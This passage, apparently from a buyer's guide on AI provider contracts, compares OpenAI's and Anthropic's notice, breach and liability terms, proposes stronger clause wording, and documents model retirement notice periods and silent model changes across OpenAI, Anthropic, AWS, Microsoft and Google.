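A company could miss all five indicators and still score 95, so a buyer should read the individual company's report and not rely on the total. Other indicators cover which outside products and large customers use the model. This information helps researchers trace a model's effects, but it doesn't show whether the provider tells those customers about changes. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored well above the rest, but Stanford CRFM found the gap especially large for disclosures about data and other inputs, which are of little use to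 an integrator who needs warnings.

The index also credits a company for publishing a protocol, whether or not the company follows it. The models it covered, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, now have successors. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed nearly everything OpenAI disclosed, and more. One of the two exceptions was a bug bounty programme that covers the model and pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

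Providers share some evidence only in private, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that they increasingly share information this way. A serious buyer can ask for it. OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports on request, at most once a year. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* entitles customers to a summary of its most recent penetration test, in which outside testers try to break into its systems. These rights belong to customers, but a prospective buyer can make seeing the documents a condition of signing.

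### What the standard terms promise

The table compares OpenAI's Services Agreement with Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, which are the companies' main business contracts. It also compares their data processing addenda (DPAs), which cover personal data that customers send to the service.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents | Notice of personal data breaches "without undue delay" after becoming aware | Notice of personal data breaches within 48 hours of becoming aware |
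| Changes to the service | Email if an update materially reduces functionality; beta services may change without notice | No specific promise; the service comes "as is" |
| Withdrawal of a model | No specific clause | No specific clause |
| Provider's right to end the contract early | Mainly for breach or insolvency | For any reason, with 30 days' notice |
| Liability | Up to 12 months' fees; usually no lost profits | Up to 12 months' fees; no lost profits or cost of substitute services |
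| Notices to the customer | Account email address; valid when sent | Address the customer supplied; valid on receipt |
| Notices to the provider | contract-notices@openai.com, with a copy to a postal address | notices@anthropic.com |

The wording of OpenAI's main agreement dates from May 2025. OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found that the newer version contained the same exit clause and exclusion of lost profits.

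Anthropic sets a firmer deadline for reporting data breaches, but OpenAI defines a breach more broadly, including breaches at its subprocessors and at any other company acting on its behalf. Anthropic defines a breach as one "of Anthropic's security". It accepts responsibility for its subprocessors elsewhere in the addendum, but a customer could face an argument about whether the 48-hour deadline applies when an intruder gets in through a supplier. OpenAI told its users about the breach at Mixpanel, although that breach might have fallen outside even OpenAI's definition. The definition covers only data OpenAI handles on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI arguably collected the analytics for its own purposes.

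Neither company's promise on incidents covers a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, a stolen access key that exposes no personal data, or a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's security measures include a programme for fixing vulnerabilities promptly, but no duty to tell customers about them. Customers have a wider duty to report, since both companies require them to give prompt notice if they learn that someone has broken into their account.

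OpenAI's clause on reduced functionality is the closest thing in either contract to a promise about model changes. It would probably apply if OpenAI withdrew a model without an adequate replacement, but probably not if an update made a model write dates differently, since the service could still do everything it did before. The clause also sets no deadline, so OpenAI could comply by sending the email after the update.

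OpenAI's warranty that its services will materially conform to its documentation is less obvious but may help more. The documentation includes anything OpenAI publishes as documentation, so a customer could argue that OpenAI's published promises about snapshots and notice periods are part of the contract. OpenAI can edit those pages, so the customer should save copies when it signs and, if possible, attach them to the order. Anthropic's commercial terms include no such warranty.

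An integrator may recover little money even for a clear breach of contract. Suppose it pays OpenAI $4,000 a month and loses $200,000 in profit after OpenAI fails to send a notice it owed. The integrator could recover at most $48,000, and if the notice concerned a model change, it could normally recover nothing for lost profits. If the notice concerned a personal data breach, it could claim lost profits up to the same limit, because OpenAI lifts its exclusion of lost profits for breaches of its security measures, which include the promise to report personal data breaches. Anthropic has no such exception, and it also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service, which an integrator may need after a sudden change.

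An integrator that buys through a hosting platform has to check the platform's terms on each of these subjects, because the provider's promises to direct customers may not cover the integrator. The companies' roles can be confusing. For example, the software company Bryter offers its customers Claude models through Microsoft Foundry. Bryter's *Addendum Claude* lists Anthropic as a subprocessor and describes Microsoft as supplying only the infrastructure, without processing the content of prompts and outputs. A buyer in Bryter's position should find out whether Anthropic or Microsoft would report a breach, and to whom.

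### What counts as an event and when the clock starts

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which apply to companies that sell to OpenAI, are the best published model for stronger terms. They go well beyond what OpenAI promises its own customers. Suppliers must report actual or suspected incidents within 48 hours, including disruptions to the availability of OpenAI's data, and must promptly report any vulnerability or emerging threat that could compromise their service. An integrator can draw on these terms to define which events require notice.

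> Weak: The provider will notify the customer of any breach of the customer's personal data.
>
> Strong: The provider will notify the customer of any actual or suspected unauthorised access to the customer's data, accounts or access keys; any vulnerability that could allow such access; and any change the provider expects to alter the answers of a model the customer uses. This duty also covers events at the provider's suppliers.

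The weak clause would let the provider stay silent about a stolen key until someone used it to read personal data, while the strong one would let the integrator replace the key first. OpenAI's supplier terms require advance notice only for material changes that could affect the security or availability of OpenAI's data, so they contain no wording for the part about altered answers. The provider may reasonably ask to hold back technical details of an unfixed vulnerability, and the integrator can accept that if the provider still has to say which feature to switch off.

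A notice deadline means little unless the contract says when it starts to run. Suppose a provider's staff see unusual logins on a Monday morning. On Wednesday they find that an intruder has opened customer records, and on the following Monday outside investigators confirm which ones. With a 48-hour limit, notice is due on the first Wednesday if the period starts at suspicion, on Friday if it starts at awareness, and on the second Wednesday, nine days after the logins were seen, if it starts at confirmation.

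A notice clause is weak if it requires the provider to notify the customer within 48 hours of confirming an incident. A strong clause starts the 48 hours when staff at the provider or a supplier first have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident that affects the customer.

The weak version also lets the provider delay the deadline by investigating slowly. In Anthropic's standard clause, the notice period starts when Anthropic becomes aware of an incident. Starting it at suspicion will produce some false alarms, but the words "reasonable grounds" and "affects the customer" should exclude most of the routine alerts large companies get.

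### The first notice and who receives it

Anthropic promises to describe the nature of a breach, its likely consequences and Anthropic's response. It also promises to give the types and approximate numbers of people and records involved, where reasonably possible. These details help an integrator report to a data protection authority but are less useful to the engineer who has to contain the damage.

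A weak notice clause reads, "The provider will supply relevant information as it becomes available." A strong one reads, "In its first notice, the provider will state when the event began, whether it is continuing, which of the customer's accounts, keys, models and data it may affect, and what the customer should do now. The provider will mark anything it does not yet know and send an update at least every 24 hours."

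Without the instruction to mark unknown items, a provider might delay the whole notice until it had every answer, or omit a topic and leave the integrator to assume there was nothing to report. Anthropic's addendum also states that a notice is not an admission of fault. An integrator should accept that term because it removes one reason for the provider's lawyers to hold a notice back.

Notices can also go to the wrong person. OpenAI may send them to the account email address, and they count as given once sent. If that address belongs to a developer who has left the integrator, the notice may be valid even though nobody read it. Anthropic requires receipt for formal notices, but it may send other electronic communications through the customer's dashboard or post them on its website.

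A notice clause is weak if it says only, "The provider will send notices to the email address on the customer's account." A stronger clause would say, "Each party will name a security contact and a deputy, with a telephone number that someone answers at all hours. The provider will call that number about any urgent event and confirm by email. The parties will test the arrangement twice a year."

The telephone call matters most when an intruder may be reading the integrator's email. It also gives the integrator a person to question, instead of a general support queue.

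### Fixed snapshots and early access

Providers already offer snapshots, so the main task is to define what stays fixed besides the model's weights.

> Weak: The provider will make dated versions of its models available where practicable.
>
> Strong: Until the agreed retirement date, the provider will not change the weights, numerical precision, default settings or hidden instructions of the named snapshot. It will give 14 days' notice of any change to the safety filters or other software that could alter the snapshot's answers. In an emergency, it will instead give notice within 24 hours after the change.

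Under the weak clause, an integrator whose error rate rises has to prove that something changed, whereas the strong clause lets it first check whether it has received a notice. A provider is unlikely to agree to freeze its safety filters, because it may need to block a new attack the same day. The emergency exception lets it act that quickly without leaving customers to guess whether something changed.

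Early access lets the integrator run its own tests before a change reaches its customers, but under the standard terms the provider may still change the model after those tests. Under OpenAI's agreement, anything labelled "preview" or "early access" is a beta service, which OpenAI may change at any time without notice and for which it accepts no liability. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let it modify or end its restricted-access programmes with the "notice, if any" that each programme's terms specify.

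A weak clause on early access reads, "The provider may invite the customer to try new models before release." A strong one reads, "At least 30 days before retiring a snapshot or pointing an alias at a new one, the provider will give the customer access to the final replacement, at normal speed and usage limits, with a list of known differences in behaviour."

"Final" is the most important word in the strong clause, because it means the integrator tests what its customers will get. The usage limits also matter, because an integrator that can send only a few requests a minute may need most of the month to run a large test set.

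### Flow-down clauses and the right to leave

A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Both providers have one for personal data. OpenAI promises to impose "comparable" obligations on its subprocessors, and Anthropic promises "substantially as protective" ones. OpenAI asks more of companies that sell to it. They must hold their own suppliers to security safeguards at least as strict as OpenAI's and identify every critical supplier on request.

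Copying the same deadline into each contract is not enough, because the deadlines add up. If a supplier has 48 hours to tell the provider, the provider has 48 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator has 48 hours to tell its customers, the customers may hear six days after the supplier found out.

> Weak: The provider will require its suppliers to maintain appropriate security.
>
> Strong: The provider will require every supplier that handles the customer's data or serves the model to report, within 24 hours, any event of a kind listed in this contract, and to require the same of its own suppliers. The provider will pass each report to the customer within a further 24 hours.

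Under the strong clause, news from the provider's direct supplier reaches the integrator within two days. The clause also covers a company that only runs the servers, which a clause about personal data might miss. The integrator's promises to its own customers should allow for those two days.

If a provider gives inadequate notice, the integrator may want to end the contract. OpenAI lets a customer leave after an update that materially reduces functionality, but the customer must act within five business days of receiving OpenAI's notice, and must then give 30 days' notice itself. Few companies could test another provider's model in a week. A customer can also leave if an update weakens OpenAI's security measures, but the five business days then run from the update itself, which the clause does not require OpenAI to announce. Leaving may also be expensive, because any unpaid minimum commitment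 falls due at once when a contract ends early, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The agreement leaves unclear whether an exit after an update qualifies.

OpenAI's terms on new subprocessors are more generous than Anthropic's. An OpenAI customer has 30 days to object, and if the parties cannot resolve the objection, the customer may leave with a refund of prepaid fees for the remaining period. Anthropic allows 15 days to object and promises good-faith talks. It gives no specific right to leave over an objection, but its customers can end the main contract at any time.

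> Weak: The customer may end the contract within five business days of a notice that the service has become materially worse.
>
> Strong: If the provider withdraws or materially changes a model the customer uses, or misses a notice deadline, the customer may end the contract within the next 90 days. The customer will then owe no further minimum commitment and will receive a refund of unused prepaid fees. The provider will keep the old snapshot running during those 90 days.

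The longer period gives the integrator time to test alternatives before deciding, and makes its threat to leave credible. The exit right is also worth extending to missed deadlines, because a late notice rarely causes a loss that is easy to prove, and an integrator without that right might have no useful remedy.

### Who gets better terms

Both providers allow negotiated terms. At OpenAI, these go in an order form that both companies sign. The form ranks above every other document in the agreement, and OpenAI's later changes to its standard terms mostly do not affect it. Customers who order through an automated web page do not get this protection. A customer also cannot add clauses through its own purchase order, because OpenAI's agreement makes such clauses void. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that they override a customer's agreement in a conflict, so a negotiated clause should state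 that it prevails over those terms too. Anthropic can update its own standard terms, but any other change is valid only if both sides sign it.

Large buyers do not necessarily get better notice. Carahsoft, which resells software to the US government, publishes versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts for federal buyers. Anthropic's version follows federal rules on publicity and attaches the DPA to the order. OpenAI's version keeps the standard clause on service changes, including the window of five business days. An agency may have negotiated more in its own order, but these contracts suggest that providers adapt their terms most readily where the law requires it. If so, a European bank, whose contracts must by law include certain notice terms, is in a stronger position than an online shop of the same size.

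Providers have plausible reasons to refuse individual notice terms. If 500 customers had different deadlines and lists of required facts, the security team would have to consult 500 contracts during an incident, and would probably miss some. Warnings about suspected incidents could reach the intruder or turn out to be wrong. Keeping an old snapshot for one customer takes up servers that the provider could use for newer models.

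These are good arguments against terms that differ from customer to customer, but not against better terms for everyone. OpenAI already expects its own suppliers to report suspected incidents within 48 hours. A small supplier with a few large customers can do that more easily than OpenAI could for all its customers, but a shared announcement would reduce the work. An integrator will therefore probably do better to ask for a standard that the provider could offer to all its customers than for special treatment.

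An integrator that has to accept the standard terms can still reduce its risk by using a shared mailbox as the account address, subscribing to the provider's emails about subprocessors and deciding in advance who would use a five-day exit right. It can also keep a second provider's model tested and ready, which protects it even when no notice comes.

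## Announcing that a model will be retired

The standard contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic set no notice period for withdrawing a model, so most integrators depend on the retirement policy published by their provider or hosting platform. A retirement is easier to announce well than a breach or a vulnerability, because the provider chooses the date and nothing has gone wrong yet. But the published dates suggest that OpenAI, Google and AWS each gave less than their promised notice at least once in 2026.

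### From the decision to the first failed request

Providers retire models mainly to free computing power. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it needs the capacity for new releases. It acknowledges that users have to move to new versions, that researchers lose models they were studying, and that retirement carries risks for safety and for the models' welfare. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again one day. In a 2026 email to developers, quoted in the post *Deprecation notice* on its developer forum, OpenAI instead said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models.

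These reasons explain why a model eventually has to be retired, but not why it is retired on a particular date. Customers can sometimes pay to keep using a model for longer. OpenAI tells developers that they may in some cases be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. On Amazon Bedrock, the companies that develop the models can charge more for older ones in their last months.

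The provider then chooses a replacement to recommend. Microsoft does this only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, because better models appear so quickly that an earlier choice might be out of date. But a recommended replacement can be close to retirement itself. In June 2026, Microsoft listed gpt-4.1-mini as the replacement for gpt-4o-mini, which was due to retire on 1 October, but gpt-4.1-mini was due to retire on 14 October. An integrator that followed this advice without checking the second date could have had to switch models twice in two weeks.

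Anthropic publishes a "not sooner than" retirement date for each active model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026, so Anthropic could announce that model's retirement at any time.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers using Claude Opus 4.5 that it would retire the model 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Anthropic emails customers who actively use a model on its own API (the interface through which software sends requests) and adds an entry to its public list. The entry for Opus 4.5 gives the model's name, the retirement date and the recommended replacement, Claude Opus 5.5. It also includes a warning that the retirement covers claude-opus-4-5, the same model's name without a date. A developer might otherwise expect the shorter name to keep working and point to a newer model.

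During the notice period, the integrator has to find every program that uses the old model, test a replacement model and switch to it. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage by model and access key, which helps them find forgotten programs. The old model keeps working until 22 January. After that, each request returns a "404" error, the standard web code for something the server cannot find.

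Some platforms close a model to new customers before shutting it down. This keeps those customers from building on a model that will soon be retired and limits the capacity the platform has to keep available.

### Published notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models (those released for ordinary business use), the longest minimum among the companies that develop their own models. It gives much less notice for previews, which are early versions for trying out. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most models and 45 days for the rest, and the integrator has to check a model's information page to see which applies. The 45-day period is shorter than the notice Anthropic gives its direct customers.

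Microsoft, by contrast, normally sets a model's retirement date at launch, 18 months ahead, so it makes no separate announcement. It emails a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. An integrator that waits for this email instead of looking up the date at launch may have two months to prepare rather than 18.

Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once it has released the next stable version, and its lifecycle rules don't specify how many days' notice it will give. Google also sells the same models through a separate service for developers, the Gemini API, which has its own retirement dates.

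| Service | Notice promised | New customers | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image generation; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No general restriction stated | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No general restriction stated | Fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Blocked once notice begins | Fail |
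| Amazon Bedrock, older models | 6 months | Blocked once notice begins | Fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date normally set 18 months ahead; email 60 days before, or 30 for previews | Blocked 12 months after launch | Go to a replacement or fail, depending on the deployment |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version; no fixed number of days | Blocked one month before | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for previews; varies for stable models | Sometimes blocked before any announcement | Often go to a replacement |

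OpenAI may shorten its notice periods when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Microsoft may retire a model on an emergency basis if it finds compliance or security problems in it. Neither company sets a minimum notice period for these cases. AWS applies OpenAI's terms, including the exception, to GPT-6.1 Sol on Bedrock, so a customer there could get less notice than Bedrock's usual six months.

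Some exception of this kind is necessary, because a model found to leak customers' data should not run for another six months. But customers can judge whether a provider has used the exception properly only if the provider tells them when it is using it.

### Promised and actual notice

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both for shutdown on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six-month minimum for generally available models. OpenAI's three-month category covers specialised variants, such as models for coding or deep research, and its list does not place GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in that category. Alongside the dates, OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice and does not say whether it is relying on the exception for safety or compliance.

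OpenAI had probably already published the minimum when it gave this notice, which would rule out one possible defence. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, an article on a small technology site, quotes the same minimums above a list of shutdowns that starts on 10 August 2026. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI had made the promise before October.

Customers had an earlier hint in January, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February, but that nothing would change in the API "at this time". A cautious integrator might have started testing alternatives then, but could not have planned around the announcement because OpenAI gave no date for any change to the API.

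OpenAI gave many other models longer notice in 2026. GPT-5.1 got 182 days and the speech model gpt-realtime got 184. The coding model gpt-5.3-codex also got 182 days, although OpenAI promises only three months for models of that type. Some models got only about three months, including the image model gpt-image-2, with 92 days, and the speech model tts-1, with 97. But among the general-purpose text models on OpenAI's current list, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions got less than six months. These models are probably hard to replace at short notice, since integrators have had years to adjust their prompts to GPT-4o.

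Anthropic has kept its promise to give at least 60 days' notice, but it now gives little more than that. Users of Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice in 2025. In each of its six announcements since December 2025, Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days. For Opus 4.5, the 60 days include Christmas and New Year, when many companies avoid changing their software.

Anthropic's list is less reliable as a record of its past advice. The entry for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose retirement Anthropic announced in October 2025, recommends moving to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released in September 2026, so Anthropic has evidently updated its old entries. This helps customers who consult the list late, but it hides the original advice from a buyer checking Anthropic's record.

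AWS promises at least six months' notice before it retires older models on Bedrock, and usually gives it. But AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows shorter periods for several old Claude models in some regions. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, customers had 34 days' notice of Claude 3 Haiku's retirement, from 10 October to 13 November 2026. In most other regions, they had the full six months, from March to September. AWS's list doesn't explain the difference.

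Google's notice periods for its Gemini API vary the most. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, 11 days later. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer pointed out that Google's own rule was to give at least two weeks' notice for previews.

Google has also given little or no public notice before retiring some stable models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, 56 days later, it announced in a single release-notes entry that the model was deprecated and that requests for it were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have warned customers by email. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, got 14 days' notice. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that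 copies companies' announcements, Google deprecated the model on 1 December and will send its requests to another model from 15 December.

A provider's assurance that a model is not deprecated can lapse within weeks, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published a shutdown date for the model but removed it on 3 August 2026, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation. On 18 September, Google wrote that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and stopped serving it through the Gemini API on 1 December, which gave integrators that had relied on Google's September statement 29 days to move.

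### One model with several retirement dates

A developer looking up GPT-4.1's retirement date will find at least five answers, because companies that offer the model set their own schedules.

| Where customers use GPT-4.1 | Last date or retirement date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | 1 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | 14 October 2026, as listed in June 2026 |
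| OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 |
| Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for US public bodies | 14 October 2027 |

The Copilot date comes from GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) and the government date from a separate Microsoft schedule. Under Microsoft's June schedule, a company that used GPT-4.1 through Foundry would have lost it three months before OpenAI's direct customers did. The order is reversed for GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on 11 December 2026, while Microsoft's June schedule had it running until 6 February 2027. So integrators can't assume that a hosting platform will always retire models later than the developer does, or always earlier.

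The online shop from the earlier example would have run into the same problem if its chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Bedrock. Anthropic retired that model on its own API on 30 November 2026, but it will run on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months longer. A developer at the shop who saw only Anthropic's announcement might have rushed the change unnecessarily. But customers should expect higher prices, set by Anthropic, from 8 January, when the model enters what AWS calls "public extended access".

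Retirement dates can differ even within one platform. Microsoft retired two versions of gpt-4o on 31 March 2026 for customers whose requests it processed in a single region, but on 1 October for most others. A notice therefore needs to state the model, its exact version, the service, the type of deployment and the date.

### Dates that software can read

An integrator that uses many models can have a program check their retirement dates every day, so it does not have to rely on someone reading an email. The main platforms offer different ways to do this.

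OpenAI includes a shutdown_date field in its API's list of models. A program can check this list for the models an integrator uses and raise an alarm if a date appears. The field is optional, so an empty one does not guarantee that the model will remain available. On Bedrock, the equivalent field is modelLifecycle, which shows whether a model is active, "Legacy" (AWS's word for deprecated) or at the end of its life. The program has to check the region the integrator uses, because the same model can be active in one region and Legacy in another.

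Microsoft provides a status and a date for each model, but the status names are confusing. The words in its documentation don't match the words that its API returns:

| What customers can do | Name in Microsoft's documentation | Status its API returns |
|---|---|---|
| Existing customers can use the model, new ones cannot | Deprecated | Deprecating |
| Nobody can use the model | Retired | Deprecated |

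If a developer read the documentation and wrote a program to raise an alarm when a model becomes "Deprecated", the alarm would go off only after the model had stopped working. Microsoft advises checking the retirement date as well, since the status can lag behind it. Ignoring the status and raising the alarm a set number of days before the retirement date would be safer still.

Other companies add to the confusion over "deprecated". GitHub, for example, used it to announce that it had already removed GPT-4.1 from Copilot. Writers of notices can avoid the problem by leaving the word out and giving the date from which requests will fail.

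Customers of Microsoft can also set up alerts through Azure Service Health, the company's system for reporting problems and planned changes. The alerts can go by email, by text message, or to another program. To receive them, customers have to select "Azure OpenAI Service", because Microsoft Foundry doesn't appear in the list of services.

Anthropic's retirement page doesn't describe such a field for the Claude API. Customers can monitor the page for changes and compare it with their exported usage records.

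### Automatic upgrade or failure

Requests to a retired model fail at OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. Microsoft upgrades many deployments automatically, and Google often does the same on its Gemini API.

On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two gpt-4o versions from its "Standard" deployments, which process requests in a single region, and automatically switched those customers to gpt-5.1. Until then, gpt-5.1 had not been available as a Standard deployment anywhere. Microsoft added it to all eight affected regions as part of the upgrade.

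Customers could have tested gpt-5.1 beforehand on a "Global Standard" deployment, which may process requests outside the region. But some customers choose Standard because their data has to stay in one region. They would have had to test with invented data, or wait until the new model was answering real requests to see how it handled them.

The upgrade did prevent an outage for companies that had missed the notice, but whether an upgrade is better than an outage depends on the product. If the shop's chatbot stopped working, its developers would hear about it within minutes, but shoppers would get no answers until someone fixed it. If the platform switched the chatbot to a new model, shoppers would still get answers, and a few wrong ones about parcels would do limited harm. For software that screens job applicants, an outage would probably be less harmful than an upgrade, because an untested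 model could reject suitable people for weeks before anyone noticed.

An automatic switch does not always prevent failures. When Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, it warned that the newer model did not accept some old settings and handled calls to outside tools differently. Integrators that relied on those features had to rewrite their requests. Google also charges the new model's price after a switch, so a customer's bill can change even if the customer does nothing.

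Microsoft lets Standard customers choose to upgrade when it makes a new version the default, upgrade only when the old version retires, or never upgrade and let the deployment stop. It does not automatically upgrade "provisioned" deployments, in which the customer reserves computing capacity, so a customer with both types could have its Standard deployment switch to the new model while its provisioned one stops.

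### How notice fails

A provider's retirement email sometimes doesn't match its public list of deprecations. In *Has gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview been deprecated?*, Benjamin_Hughes said that Google had emailed on 14 October 2025 to say the model's last day would be 9 December. Hughes could not find that date in Google's deprecations list or release notes, and the model was still working when Hughes posted. Google's staff replied that the documentation showed the model as shut down on 9 December. An email with no matching public entry is hard to trust because it might be a mistake or a fraud.

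OpenAI's 2026 email about older models caused similar uncertainty. The forum post that quotes it includes a correction that the model text-embedding-3-small is not being deprecated. The post also lists 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for the speech model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, but OpenAI now gives the date as 6 January 2027, with a notice date of 1 October 2026. An integrator that had hurried to meet the July date would have done so unnecessarily.

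Two companies can also publish different retirement dates for the same service. Anthropic says its retirement dates apply to Claude models on Microsoft Foundry. That would keep Claude Opus 4.5 available there until 22 January 2027, but Microsoft's schedule in June gave 19 October 2026. Microsoft lists the model as a preview and sometimes extends the dates of previews, so it may have changed this date since. A customer that finds such a conflict should ask for a written answer and plan for the earlier date until it gets one.

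A notice can also reach people who can't act on it. Microsoft emails the owners of a subscription, who may be IT administrators or managers who don't know which product uses the model. Anthropic emails customers of its own API, but tells customers on cloud platforms, including platforms it operates itself, to check the retirement dates rather than rely on an email. At GitHub, developers may know that they need to change models, but an administrator may first have to enable the replacement.

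Restrictions on new customers can also affect existing ones. On Bedrock, a customer may lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days without using it, so an integrator that runs a report once a month could lose access well before the model's official last day. Microsoft determines existing-customer status separately for each subscription. A company that sets up a new subscription, perhaps to separate testing from live use, therefore cannot deploy a deprecated model there, even if it uses the same model elsewhere.

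Google closed Gemini 2.5 Pro to new users before documenting the restriction. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, c-endo reported that requests from a new project failed although Google's lifecycle page still listed the model as available until 16 October 2026. Google's staff replied that the company was limiting the model to people who had already used it, in order to maintain capacity. They didn't say what counted as a new user, and other developers in the thread asked Google to document the rule. Google added it to the release notes on 18 September.

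Fine-tuned models are the easiest to overlook, because an integrator that has trained its own version may think of it as separate from the original. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned model ends on the same day as the model it is based on, so every fine-tuned version of GPT-4o listed for retirement will stop on 14 January 2027. The integrator then has to train a new version as well as test it. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, eight days earlier, and has already stopped accepting them from organisations that had not recently used a fine-tuned model.

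The replacement may also lack a feature the old model had. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer described running large batches of requests through a fine-tuned version of that model on Google Cloud. According to Google's documentation, fine-tuned Gemini 3 models could not process batches, so the developer saw no equivalent replacement. The developer also could not tell when the old model would be retired, because Google Cloud listed the date as 20 October 2026 while the Gemini API's list showed no date.

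Microsoft keeps fine-tuned models longer. In May 2026, it planned to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 1 October 2027, a year longer than the original. This won't help most integrators that trained their versions at OpenAI. Microsoft invited them to retrain on Foundry with their existing training data, but they had to become fine-tuning customers by 31 March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI announced when GPT-4o would end.

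## Telling customers when a model changes under the same name

Integrators find out quickly when a provider retires a model, because requests usually fail. If the provider instead changes the model but keeps its name, requests still work and only the answers differ, so integrators depend on an announcement to learn of the change. Providers announce some of these changes, but in two well-documented cases Anthropic did not fully explain a decline in quality until weeks after it began.

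### What a fixed snapshot protects

The table shows which changes a fixed snapshot protects an integrator from.

| What can change | Does a fixed snapshot protect the integrator? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot behind an alias | Yes | Checking that the name is not itself an alias |
| Serving software and hardware | No | Regular testing |
| Numerical precision | No | A contract term that fixes it |
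| Hidden system text | No | Calling the API directly instead of using the provider's finished products |
| Safety filters | No | Software that recognises refusals and error codes |
| Routing to another model | No | Checking which model the response names |
| Default settings, such as reasoning effort | No | Setting each value explicitly in the request |

Aliases differ in whether customers can test a new version before the switch and return to the old one afterwards. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini and several other audio aliases at snapshots it had released on 15 December. Customers had four weeks to test the new versions before the switch, and OpenAI's changelog named the old snapshots so that they could go back. The alias chat-latest offers neither option. The changelog has six entries for it between 5 May and 24 November 2026, 23 to 62 days apart. Apart from a link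 to further reading, the entries don't describe any difference in behaviour or give a dated name for the version that customers are losing. In August, OpenAI also changed what the alias stands for, from ChatGPT's latest "Instant" model to the latest model available to paying users.

Google Cloud has "auto-updated" aliases, which always point to the latest stable version of a model. In its list, the alias gemini-2.0-flash points to the version gemini-2.0-flash-001, but the alias gemini-2.5-pro points to a version with the same name.

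The model behind a preview name may change even when the name includes a date. In May 2025, Google announced that requests for the March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) would go to the May preview (05-06) and that "no action is required", as a developer quotes in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). Google later redirected the May preview too. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the answers had become less detailed and less correct, and a reply confirmed that requests now went to gemini-2.5-pro. According to a developer in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, the first redirect did not apply to customers of Vertex, Google's cloud service. If so, the same name led to different models depending on where the customer had bought access.

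Providers also change the software that runs a model. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI logged an improvement that made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster, and said the weights were unchanged. Unchanged weights don't guarantee identical answers. If two candidates for the next piece of text are almost equally likely, a small difference in how the computer rounds numbers can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

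Safety systems can block a request or send it to a weaker model. In early 2026, OpenAI ran automated checks for suspicious cybersecurity work by customers of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that users flagged by these checks might have their requests rerouted to the older GPT-5.2. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says that rerouting was already under way while notifications to users were still planned. In the API, OpenAI returns an error instead, which is easier for an integrator to handle because its software can recognise an error code, whereas a weaker model's answer looks like any other. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI now tells users when a request needs extra safety checks and lets them retry it with a faster but possibly less capable model.

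Default settings apply whenever an integrator doesn't choose a value. The default for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, was medium in OpenAI's GPT-5 and none in GPT-5.1, so an integrator that changed only the model name would have got much less reasoning. Defaults can also change for existing models. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI extended its default for caching prompts (keeping processed text for reuse in later requests) to 24 hours, except for organisations with zero data retention. An integrator that had told its own customers how long the provider kept their text may have had to correct that.

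### What providers promise and log

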